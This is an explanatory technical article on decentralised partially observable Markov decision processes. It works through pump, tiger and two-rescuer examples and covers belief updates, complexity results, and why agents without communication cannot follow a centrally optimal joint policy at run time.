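# Decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, and why their agents cannot be centrally optimised at run time

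## Decisions under uncertainty, by one agent and by a team

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of several agents that share one reward but see different things, and each agent must act only on its own observations. In robot football, a typical case, the robots on a side play for the same score, but each has its own view of the pitch and they can exchange little information during play. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) lists robot football alongside power grid control and several kinds of networking problem. The Dec-POMDP extends two older models that have a single decision maker, and its difficulties are easiest to see by comparison with them.

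### One agent that sees everything

In a Markov decision process (MDP), one agent sees the whole situation at each step and chooses an action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The horizon is the number of steps for which the agent acts. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon. The process is called Markov because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and the action.

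Suppose a pump is either sound or worn, and each morning its operator decides whether to run or repair it. A sound pump earns 10 for a day's running and has a 20 per cent chance of being worn by evening. A worn pump earns 2 for a day's running and stays worn. A repair costs 5, takes the whole day and always leaves the pump sound.

The operator can solve this by working backwards from the last day. On that day, there is no later day to benefit from a repair, so the operator runs the pump in either state. With two days left, a sound pump is worth 10 today plus 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 tomorrow, or 18.4 in total. A worn pump is worth 2 + 2 = 4 if the operator just runs it, and −5 + 10 = 5 if the operator repairs it first. The same arithmetic one day further back gives the last row.

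| Days left | Sound pump | Worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run, worth 10 | run, worth 2 |
| 2 | run, worth 18.4 | repair, worth 5 |
| 3 | run, worth 25.72 | repair, worth 13.4 |

This method is called dynamic programming. Computing each row requires only the row above it, so the work grows with the number of states, actions and steps, not with the number of ways the days might turn out.

### One agent that sees imperfectly

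Suppose now that a sealed housing hides the pump, and the operator has only a warning light to go by. At the end of each day the light comes on with probability 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. (The operator counts the takings only after the last day, since the daily sum would give the pump's state away.)

The problem has become a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probabilities O(o | a, s′) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Because the operator cannot see the state, a policy must map sequences of observations to actions. The MDP is the special case in which every observation identifies the state. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. A light that is either on or off, checked once a day, can produce more than a million different records in twenty days.

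Fortunately the operator does not need the record. It is enough to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the states given everything so far, and to revise it each day by Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a).

The sum gives the probability of each state the pump could be in after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which that observation is more likely. Dividing by the overall probability of observing o makes the new beliefs add up to one.

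Suppose the operator starts with a pump known to be sound and runs it for a day. Before the operator checks the light, the belief that the pump is worn is 0.2. If the light is on, the pump is either worn, with a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or sound with a false alarm, with a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The belief that it is worn therefore rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or two-thirds. If the light is off, the belief falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5 per cent. If the operator runs the pump again after an alarm and the light then stays off, the prediction raises the belief from 0.67 to 0.73, and the observation lowers it to about 0.38.

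The operator can discard the old readings because of the Markov assumption. Given the present state, earlier events have no further bearing on what comes next, so the past matters only as evidence about the present state, and the belief state holds all of that evidence. A plan's expected reward is the average of what it would earn from each state s, weighted by b(s), so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same expected reward under every plan. The next belief also depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin define this as a statistic that, once known, leaves the probabilities of interest unchanged by the rest of the data.

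A POMDP is thus equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, so dynamic programming applies again. With a belief of two-thirds and three days left, a repair is worth 13.4 and running the pump about 12.7, so the operator should repair. With two days left, running the pump is worth 8.8 and a repair 5.

POMDPs are still hard to solve. Different histories of actions and observations can lead to different beliefs, so there may be exponentially many beliefs to consider. Whoever updates the belief must also know all the past actions and observations, which is taken for granted when there is only one agent.

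### Two agents who choose separately

When there is more than one decision maker, each one's best choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two operators who can't communicate each go to one of two pumps, north or south. Fixing either pump takes both operators. Fixing the north pump is worth 10 to each of them and fixing the south pump is worth 6, but if they split up, they fix nothing.

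| | Second operator goes north | Second operator goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **First operator goes north** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First operator goes south** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy (one policy per agent) in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If uᵢ(π) is agent i's expected payoff under the joint policy π, then π is a Nash equilibrium when uᵢ(π) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ is the other agents' unchanged policies. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) uses this definition for employees who each maximise their own pay under rules that the head of an organisation has set.

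"Both north" and "both south" are equilibria. An operator who expects the other to go south, for example, gets 6 by also going south and nothing by going north. When all agents have the same payoff, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its own policy, the change would raise everyone's payoff, and the original joint policy would not have been the best. Some equilibria, such as "both south", are not the best joint policy.

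### How hard a problem is to compute

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. Its standard classes contain yes-or-no problems, so researchers restate "find the best policy" as "is there a policy with an expected total reward of at least K?". Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n.
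- NP contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that always guesses right, can solve in polynomial time; put differently, a "yes" has a proof that an ordinary computer can check quickly.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time, at most 2 to the power nᵏ for some constant k.
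- NEXP contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is quick, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all.

A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that, for horizons shorter than the number of states, the yes-or-no version of the MDP is P-complete and that of the POMDP is PSPACE-complete. With two or more agents, the corresponding problem is NEXP-complete.

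Each class in the list contains the ones before it, but it is often unknown whether it is strictly larger. P is known to differ from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, which contains EXP, so no NEXP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, so NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems could still turn out to have polynomial-time algorithms. EXP is believed to differ from NEXP, but this is also unproven.

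Such beliefs can turn out wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power cn, for some constant c > 0 and n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. The new algorithm is faster than that bound but still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Fortnow still believes the two differ and sees no good approach to a proof.

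### Where the team problem came from

The problem of many agents with one goal came out of economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose the team as "a particularly simple form of organization" with which to begin a scientific study of organisations. Roy Radner developed the theory with him. Radner (2018) places it between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games, because team members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may hold different information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, contrasts teams with the usual economic schemes, in which the relevant information eventually reaches a centre that decides. In a team it never does, so everyone's decision rules must be chosen in advance. In Arrow's example, several managers each know only the supply of one resource. A joint product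 needs equal amounts of all the resources, and whatever a manager holds back has a less valuable use elsewhere. With full information, every manager would contribute the amount of the scarcest resource. Without it, and with independent supplies, the best rule is for each manager to contribute the whole supply or a common ceiling calculated beforehand, whichever is less.

Radner also showed, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes, that if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, some optimal team uses only linear rules. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that linear rules can fail to be optimal when decisions are made in sequence. In his example, a first controller sees a number exactly and incurs a cost for shifting it, and a second controller sees the result through noise and has to cancel it.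 For suitable costs, the first controller does best by pushing the number towards widely separated values that the second can easily tell apart. One crude rule of this kind brings the expected cost close to 0.40, while the best linear rules (with a constant allowed) stay near 1. Witsenhausen expected such effects to matter most where distant stations control one system, as in air traffic or space missions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple problem with just two decision makers is already NP-complete. In 2000 Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in an earlier paper with the same title as the 2002 article, connected this line of work to the MDP and introduced the names DEC-POMDP and DEC-MDP, the latter for the case in which the agents' combined observations reveal the state. They acknowledged that control theorists already had such models, and that Peshkin and colleagues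 were using essentially the same one under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game".

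## The formal definition of a Dec-POMDP

Written out in full, a Dec-POMDP is the tuple

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, b₀, T⟩.

Bernstein and colleagues defined the Dec-POMDP for two agents, and *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2008) gives the definition for any number. Notation varies by author, but the elements are much the same.

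- I is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n. The same agents act at every step.
- S is a finite set of states. A state has to include everything that affects what happens next, even if no agent can see it.
- Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to agent i. All the agents choose at the same time, and their choices make up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent that knows only its own action usually can't work out this probability, even if it knows the state.
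- R(s, a) is the reward. There is one number for the whole team, so no agent can gain at another's expense.
- Ωᵢ is the finite set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o | a, s′) is the probability of the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) when joint action a has led to state s′. Agent i receives only oᵢ. The observations can be correlated, as when the same fog misleads two cameras.
- b₀ is the probability distribution over the first state. Bernstein and colleagues use a single known start state instead, which comes to the same thing, since one can add a dummy state from which the first step leads to each real state with the right probability.
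- T is the horizon. For problems with no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 takes its place, and a reward t steps ahead then counts γᵗ times as much as one today.

At each step, the agents act, the team earns its reward, the state changes, and each agent receives an observation of the new state. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes this order, in which the first action comes before any observation, though some authors add an observation at the start. Each agent remembers all its own actions and observations but does not see those of the other agents.

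In planning problems, the agents usually don't see the reward either. A visible reward could reveal the state, as the daily takings would have done for the pump operator, so a modeller who wants the agents to see it should include it in their observations. But the agents do know the model. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) makes this assumption, as does the vast majority of work on Dec-POMDPs. Every agent can therefore know all the probabilities and rewards in the tuple, and even the other agents' policies, without knowing what the others have just observed.

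### Histories and policies

Agent i's local history hᵢ is everything it has observed and done so far. A local policy πᵢ maps each possible local history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) has one local policy for each agent.

In a standard test problem, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, two agents face two closed doors. A tiger is behind the left or right door with equal probability, and the other door is safe. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Once either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is randomly drawn again.

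This tree shows a local policy for three steps. The agent starts at the top and follows the branch that matches what it hears.

```
listen
├── hears left:  listen
│   ├── hears left:  open right
│   └── hears right: listen
└── hears right: listen
    ├── hears left:  listen
    └── hears right: open left
```

The tree branches on observations but not on the agent's own actions, because an agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from that policy and its past observations.

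Some researchers use simpler policies that depend only on the latest observation. In *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history, although they do well in some easier problems. In the tiger problem, a single sound is right 85 per cent of the time, while two sounds that agree are right 97 per cent of the time.

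The definition of a joint policy rules out many reasonable-sounding plans. For example, after two rounds of listening, the agents have heard four sounds between them. Someone who had heard all four could use the rule "both open the right door if at least three of the four came from the left". The rule is not a joint policy, because each agent's action would depend on sounds that only the other agent heard.

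### The value of a joint policy

The value of a joint policy is the expected total reward when all the agents follow it. Let h = (h₁, …, hₙ) be the joint history and a = (π₁(h₁), …, πₙ(hₙ)) the joint action that the policies select. With at least one step still to come after this one, the value from state s and joint history h is

V^π(s, h) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Σₒ P(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′) V^π(s′, hao),

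where hao is the joint history after action a and observation o. At the last step, the value is just R(s, a). The value of the whole policy is the average over first states, V(π) = Σₛ b₀(s) V^π(s, ∅), where ∅ is the empty history. With a discount factor, γ multiplies the second term.

The formula works backwards from the last step, like the table for the pump. *Distribution over Beliefs for Memory Bounded Dec-POMDP Planning* (2012) writes it in terms of trees, where the value of a set of trees is the reward for the actions at their roots plus the expected value of the subtrees that the agents move into. No agent could evaluate the formula for its actual situation while acting, because that requires the state and every agent's history. Someone who knows the model can evaluate it beforehand by averaging over all the possibilities.

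Suppose both agents in the tiger problem use the tree above. Each round of listening costs the team 2, so the first two steps cost 4. By the third step, each agent has heard two correct sounds with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. The possible outcomes of the third step are then:

| Third step | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
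| Both open the safe door | 0.522 | 20 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 0.368 | 9 |
| Both listen | 0.065 | −2 |
| They open different doors | 0.033 | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.011 | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.001 | −50 |

The third step has an expected reward of 9.19, so the joint policy has a value of 5.19, the highest possible over three steps. If both agents instead listened twice and then opened the door away from the latest sound, the value would be about −16.2, because they would open different doors about a quarter of the time.

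A local policy has no value of its own, as *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) points out. The tree above earns the team 5.19 if the other agent uses the same tree, but −0.28 if the other agent only ever listens. The optimisation problem is therefore to choose all the local policies together:

find π\* = (π₁\*, …, πₙ\*) that maximises V(π₁, …, πₙ),

where each πᵢ ranges over the local policies of agent i. The number of candidates grows extremely fast with the horizon.

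### Why the agents need not randomise

With a finite horizon, at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal. If agent 1 sometimes chooses at random, it could instead make all its random choices before the start, by drawing one action for every local history it might encounter, without changing the probability of anything that happens later. Each complete set of draws is a deterministic policy, so agent 1's random policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random.

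With the other agents' policies held fixed, if the lottery picks deterministic policy dₖ with probability λₖ, the team's value is the weighted average Σₖ λₖ V(dₖ, π₋₁). An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one dₖ does at least as well as the lottery. Agent 1 can switch to it without lowering the team's value. The same argument then applies to agent 2, and so on, until no agent randomises. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so one of them is optimal.

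The two pump operators who cannot communicate are a small example of this. If each tosses a fair coin to choose between north and south, they earn 4 on average. If the first operator always goes north instead, the average rises to 5, and if the second then does the same, they earn 10. A coin that both operators can see would not raise the average above 10, because it would only average over joint policies.

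Random policies are still useful in computation because many learning algorithms improve a policy by adjusting its probabilities a little at a time. Amato notes that such methods need stochastic or continuous policies.

### When the observations together reveal the state

A Dec-POMDP is jointly observable if the agents' latest observations together always identify the state. Formally, there must be a function J from joint observations to states such that J(o) = s′ whenever O(o | a, s′) > 0. A jointly observable Dec-POMDP is called a Dec-MDP.

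Suppose two robots are trying to meet on a grid, the state consists of their two positions, and each robot knows exactly where it is. This is a Dec-MDP because the robots' observations together give the whole state, although neither robot knows where the other is. The tiger problem is not a Dec-MDP, since both agents can hear the tiger on the wrong side.

Joint observability describes what someone could learn by collecting all the observations, even if no one does. The textbook chapter *Collaborative Agents* therefore sorts the models by how much the observations reveal and, separately, by whether the agents can share them freely.

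| Agents | Observations, put together | Free sharing at run time | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | reveal the state | – | MDP |
| One | leave it uncertain | – | POMDP |
| Several | reveal the state | yes | multiagent MDP |
| Several | leave it uncertain | yes | multiagent POMDP |
| Several | reveal the state | no | Dec-MDP |
| Several | leave it uncertain | no | Dec-POMDP |

If every agent can see the whole state by itself, the problem is a multiagent MDP even without any sharing.

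### When each agent has its own reward

A partially observable stochastic game has the same tuple as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ instead of the shared reward R. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a Dec-POMDP and a partially observable stochastic game with common payoffs as the same tuple under two names.

The change affects what counts as a solution. Any two joint policies in a Dec-POMDP can be compared because each has a single value, but in a game a joint policy has one value for each agent, V₁(π) to Vₙ(π), and the agents may rank the joint policies differently. Suppose that fixing the north pump now earns the first operator 10 and the second 6, while fixing the south pump earns them 6 and 10. "Both north" and "both south" are both Nash equilibria, and each is best for one of the operators. One could rank joint policies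 by the sum of the payoffs or by the lowest payoff (both give a tie here), but the model provides no reason to prefer either ranking.

The argument against randomising also fails. When agent 1 switches to a policy that is better for itself, it may make agent 2 worse off, and agent 2 may then want to switch. If the first operator wants to be at the same pump as the second, and the second wants to be left alone, one of them always has a reason to move, so the only equilibria involve random choices.

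### What the model leaves out

The tuple has no separate component for messages, so a modeller who wants the agents to talk has to write speaking as an action and hearing as an observation. To prove that this loses no generality, Seuken and Zilberstein translate a model with explicit messages into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. In the original model, the agents act, observe, and then send messages that arrive at once and intact, possibly with a penalty for sending. The translation splits each step into one for acting and one for talking, which doubles the horizon. It also doubles the number of states so that each state records which kind of step comes next. It adds the messages to the action sets, the received messages to the observation sets, and any penalty for sending to the reward function. If an agent talks when it should act, or the reverse, the team receives a reward of minus infinity, so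 no sensible policy does this.

The model also assumes a fixed team. If a modeller knows in advance who might join or leave, the tuple can list all of them, with the state recording who is present and the actions of absent agents having no effect. This doesn't work for an unforeseen newcomer, which would have no actions or observations in the tuple and no policy. The model also can't represent agents with different goals, which need the separate rewards of a stochastic game.

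### The two-rescuer problem

Two rescuers arrive at a building with a left door and a right door. A victim is equally likely to be behind either one. Each rescuer gets a private signal about which door it is, and the signal is right with probability 0.8. They can't talk, and each has to choose a door. If both choose the victim's door, the team gets a reward of 10. If both choose the wrong door, the reward is −10, and if they split up, it is −p, where p is a penalty.

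The rescuers get their signals before they choose, but in the tuple the first action comes before any observation. We can fix this by adding a first step in which the rescuers are still on their way and their actions have no effect.

| Element | In the two-rescuer problem |
|---|---|
| Agents I | first rescuer, second rescuer |
| States S | on the way, victim left, victim right |
| Actions Aᵢ | left, right (for each rescuer) |
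| Transitions P | from "on the way" to "victim left" or "victim right" with probability 0.5 each; after that, no change |
| Reward R | 0 on the way; then 10 if both take the victim's door, −10 if both take the other door, −p if they split up |
| Observations Ωᵢ | signal left, signal right (for each rescuer) |
| Observation function O | each signal matches the victim's side with probability 0.8, independently of the other signal |
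| First state b₀ | "on the way", with certainty |
| Horizon T | 2 |

Given the victim's position, both signals are right with probability 0.64, exactly one is right with probability 0.32, and both are wrong with probability 0.04. The two signals together do not determine the victim's position with certainty, so this is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

Only the second action matters, so a deterministic local policy comes down to one of four rules: follow the signal, go against it, always go left, or always go right. If v is the victim's side and πᵢ(oᵢ) is the door that rescuer i chooses after signal oᵢ, the value recursion reduces to

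V(π) = ½ Σᵥ Σₒ₁,ₒ₂ Pr(o₁ | v) Pr(o₂ | v) R(v, π₁(o₁), π₂(o₂)).

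## Why no controller can choose the joint action at run time

A controller who knew both rescuers' signals could send the two of them to the likelier door together. In a Dec-POMDP, nobody is in a position to do this while the agents are acting:

1. The best joint action generally depends on the joint history, which is everything that all the agents have observed and done.
2. At run time, each agent has only its own local history, and no centre receives the histories of all of them.
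3. Each agent's action can therefore depend only on its own local history. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes this as a product, π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), where each factor contains one agent's history and no one else's.
4. A rule that needs the joint history does not, in general, split into such factors, so the agents cannot carry it out.

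More computing power would not help, because the agents lack information. A rescuer with an unlimited computer could work out every number in this section and still not know the other rescuer's signal. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) derives a minimum loss from this lack of information. The proof starts with the information about the best action that is in the state but not in an agent's own observation. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an agent that guesses without that information will be wrong at least a certain fraction of the time, whatever method it uses. Each wrong action loses some reward, and adding up these losses over the steps gives the bound.

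The argument depends on the model's assumption that each agent sees only its own observations. It would fail if one agent could see everything the others saw and direct them, or if the agents could pool their observations instantly. It also doesn't apply when the best joint action doesn't depend on private information. Xuan and Lesser (2007), in *Decomposing Centralized Multiagent Policies*, give an example in which two agents start from opposite corners of a four-by-four grid and try to meet, each seeing only its own position. A central policy sends both towards the cell nearest the midpoint between them. If every move succeeds, they can follow this policy without communicating, since each can work out where the other is.

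If moves sometimes fail, the first agent may still be in its corner after the first step. Under the central policy, it should now go right if the other agent is also still in its corner, but down if the other has slipped one cell to the left. The first agent can't tell which has happened, so it can't follow the policy, even if it has the whole policy in memory.

### The two rescuers with and without a centre

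In the two-rescuer problem, the loss from having no centre is easy to calculate. The two signals agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94 per cent. A centre that saw both would send both rescuers to that door. When the signals disagree, the evidence cancels out and each door is equally likely, so the centre would send both rescuers to either door, with an expected reward of zero. On average it would earn

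0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.32 × 0 = 6.0.

The penalty p for splitting up does not matter to the centre, because it never splits them up.

Without a centre, the four rules open to each rescuer make sixteen pairs. Many of these have the same value by symmetry.

| Pair of rules | Value |
|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | 6 − 0.32p |
| One follows the signal, the other always takes the same door | 3 − 0.5p |
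| Both always take the same agreed door | 0 |
| One follows the signal, the other goes against it | −0.68p |
| Each always takes a different door | −p |
| One goes against the signal, the other always takes the same door | −3 − 0.5p |
| Both go against their signals | −6 − 0.32p |

If both agents follow their signals, the value is 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × (−10) − 0.32p = 6 − 0.32p. For any penalty p ≥ 0, the best choice is either for both to follow their signals or for them to agree on a door. The two choices have equal value when 0.32p = 6, or p = 18.75.

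The centre earns 6.0 on average with either penalty. With a penalty of 2, the rescuers should follow their signals, and will earn 5.36 on average, about 11 per cent less than the centre. With a penalty of 20, following the signals would earn −0.4, so they should ignore the signals and agree on a door beforehand. They then earn 0 and get no benefit from having signals.

Whether private information is worth using depends on its quality as well as on the penalty for splitting up. If each signal were right 90 per cent of the time, following the signals would be worth 8 − 0.18p, so the rescuers should follow them for any penalty up to about 44. Garrido-Merchán, who solves the problem for the same two penalties, goes too far in concluding that only the penalty matters. But it is good advice to check the penalty before concluding that agents who ignore their observations have been badly trained.

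The centre needs only one of the signals. If it sent both rescuers wherever the first rescuer's signal pointed, it would be right 80 per cent of the time and still average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The rescuers therefore already have enough evidence about the victim, and their problem is that the second rescuer doesn't know which way the first is going.

### Why a belief about the world is not enough

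The pump operator could forget the old readings and keep only a belief about the pump, but a rescuer can't rely only on a belief about the victim. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the first rescuer's signal is "left", so the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.8. The expected reward still depends on which rule the second rescuer is using.

| | Second rescuer follows the signal | Second rescuer always goes right |
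|---|---|---|
| **First rescuer goes left** | −0.4 | −20 |
| **First rescuer goes right** | −13.6 | −6 |

The belief about the victim is the same in both columns, but the best action is "left" in one and "right" in the other. If the second rescuer always goes right, the first should go right as well, although the victim is probably on the left.

If the first rescuer knows the second's policy, a joint belief over the victim's position and the second rescuer's signal is enough, because the signal and the policy determine what the second rescuer will do. For example, the probability that the victim is on the left and the second signal is also "left" is 0.64.

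Choosing an action becomes much harder if the agents have not settled their policies in advance. The second rescuer's choice then depends on a prediction of what the first will do. The first therefore needs a belief about the second's beliefs, which include beliefs about the first's beliefs, and so on without end. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalised these nested beliefs in the interactive POMDP. Garrido-Merchán points out that, in general, no finite summary of an agent's history is sufficient. Programs that use nested beliefs have to limit the depth of the hierarchy. According to Roth's *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (2007), they stop at a fixed depth, where they assume that all of an agent's actions are equally likely. A planner who chooses all the policies beforehand can avoid the regress by using an occupancy state, which is a distribution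 over the state and all the agents' histories.

### How sensible choices can clash

Giving every agent a copy of the best central policy does not guarantee that they coordinate. Each agent would estimate the state from its own observations, look up the best joint action for that estimate, and carry out its own part, so agents with different estimates could follow different joint actions.

Roth shows what goes wrong in a version of the tiger problem in which each sound is right 70 per cent of the time and the agents continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9. A centre that heard every sound would open a door once it was 84.5 per cent sure where the tiger was, which takes two more sounds from one side than from the other. Suppose each agent listens twice and applies this rule to its own sounds. An agent that hears the tiger on the same side both times is 84.5 per cent sure and opens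 the other door. About 9 per cent of the time, the agents will open different doors, for a penalty of 100 each time. Almost half the time, one will open a door while the other is still listening.

An agent that knew what its partner was about to do would often choose a different action. For example, if the agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice learns that its partner will listen again, it should listen too, because listening is worth 20.13 in expected future reward and opening the right door only 8.33. If it learns instead that its partner is about to open the left door, it should also open the left door, even though the tiger is probably there, because doing so is worth −22.70, compared with −83.62 if they open different doors.

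Roth prevents such clashes by having the agents act only on what they all know. Each agent lists every sequence of joint observations that the team could have received, with its probability, without using its own observations. They all compute the same list and apply the same deterministic rule to it, so they always choose the same joint action. But this coordination requires them to ignore their own evidence. After one round of listening, the value under Roth's rule is 29.2 for listening again and 10.1 for opening a door together. The list is symmetric between the two doors, so more listening favours neither door until an agent sends a message.

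### When free messages solve the problem

Suppose each agent can broadcast its latest observation instantly, without errors and without reducing the reward. The agents start with the same belief b₀ and the same deterministic joint policy, so they can all work out the first joint action. After the broadcast, they all know the joint observation too. Each can then update its belief by Bayes' rule, as the pump operator did, but using the joint action and joint observation. They all reach the same new belief, look up the same joint action and carry out their own parts of it.

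Every agent now runs a copy of the same controller. The problem has become a multiagent POMDP, which one can solve as an ordinary POMDP by treating each joint action as one action and each joint observation as one observation. A Dec-MDP becomes an MDP in the same way. Pynadath and Tambe proved this in 2002. They also showed that if messages are free, no communication policy is better than broadcasting everything at every step.

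Agents can sometimes do nearly as well by sharing less. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024), each agent sends only the action it recommends. The others keep track of the beliefs that the sender might hold and discard any that would have led to a different recommendation. The method comes close to centralised performance when a recommendation rules out most of the possible beliefs, but it works less well when many beliefs lead to the same recommendation. The messages still have to be free, instant and reliable.

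### Messages that are costly, late or occasional

If sending a message carries a penalty, each agent has to decide when to send one based on its own local history, so the agents face another decentralised problem.

Suppose the first rescuer can call the second, and each call reduces the team's reward by c. If the first always calls to report the signal, and both go where it points, the team earns 6 − c. They can do better by agreeing that the first will call only if the signal is "left". Silence then means "right", and the team earns 6 − c/2 because the first calls only half the time. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, this is better than not communicating if c is less than 1.28. With a penalty of 20, it is better if c is less than 12.

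Xuan and Lesser use silence in the same way. If the first agent on the grid has agreed to call whenever it is stuck in its corner, the second can infer from silence that the first has moved. The agents also don't need to talk if the same joint action is best in every situation they might be in.

In longer problems, the value of a message depends on what the other agents have seen and on what they may say later. The planner has to choose rules for messages and actions together, and the problem remains NEXP-complete, as Roth reports. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that this is also true when messages can get lost.

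System designers therefore tend to use rules of thumb. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) assigns a penalty to every use of a radio channel by a search-and-rescue team. Each agent compares a message's immediate value with its penalty instead of solving the full problem. The penalty depends heavily on the message's format. A report of a survivor's location takes 18 bits, while a status report in English takes about 1,480. In Roth's experiments with the tiger problem, agents sent a message only if they expected it to improve the team's next action by more than the penalty for sending it. They sent 82.3 per cent fewer messages than agents who shared everything, but received only 74.4 per cent as much reward.

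Delays cause trouble even if sending messages carries no penalty. Roth worked on a team of football-playing robot dogs that each processed 20 camera images a second. At first, each robot broadcast everything it knew. Messages took half a second to arrive on average, long enough for the receiver to process ten more images, and some took five seconds. Because their clocks were not synchronised, the robots had trouble telling which observation was the latest. The flood of messages also slowed the robots down and occasionally crashed them. The developers then had the robots broadcast their positions only twice a second, report the ball only if they had seen it since their last message, and trust their own observations first. The team won its league's world championship in 2002.

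If every message takes exactly k steps to arrive, the agents all know the joint history up to k steps ago. Each still has to act on k steps of observations that the others haven't received.

### Choosing the same action from different beliefs

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, study what agents can achieve by reasoning about the observations they haven't shared. In the paper, a team's choices are consistent if all the agents select the same joint action. A stricter condition requires that joint action to be the one that would be best if the agents pooled all their data.

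In their method, an agent lists the observations that its partner might have made and finds the best joint action for each possibility. This gives the probability that each joint action is the best one. If the highest probability passes a set threshold, the agent selects that action, and otherwise it asks to communicate. The agent then repeats this reasoning from its partner's side, for every history the partner might have, to estimate the chance that the partner will select the same action. Finally, it checks whether sharing data would improve the result even if both agents have selected the same action.

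They tested this on two simulated agents looking for fires on a grid, with sensors that were correct 75 per cent of the time. The agents received more reward when they were less uncertain about where the fires were. On a two-by-two grid, each agent had privately observed that the right-hand cell was empty. One observation still left that cell the most uncertain one nearby, so agents that used only their own data both moved to it. This was the wrong choice, because the two observations together made the cell below more uncertain. The new method sent both agents to the cell below. Measured on the pooled data, its return was −1.31, the same as with full sharing, compared with −1.37 for agents that used only their own data.

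The second test used a four-by-four grid, with two private observations per agent and four rounds of planning.

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication | Return on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| Own data only | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Earlier consistency method | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| New method, fewer messages | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| New method, more messages | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

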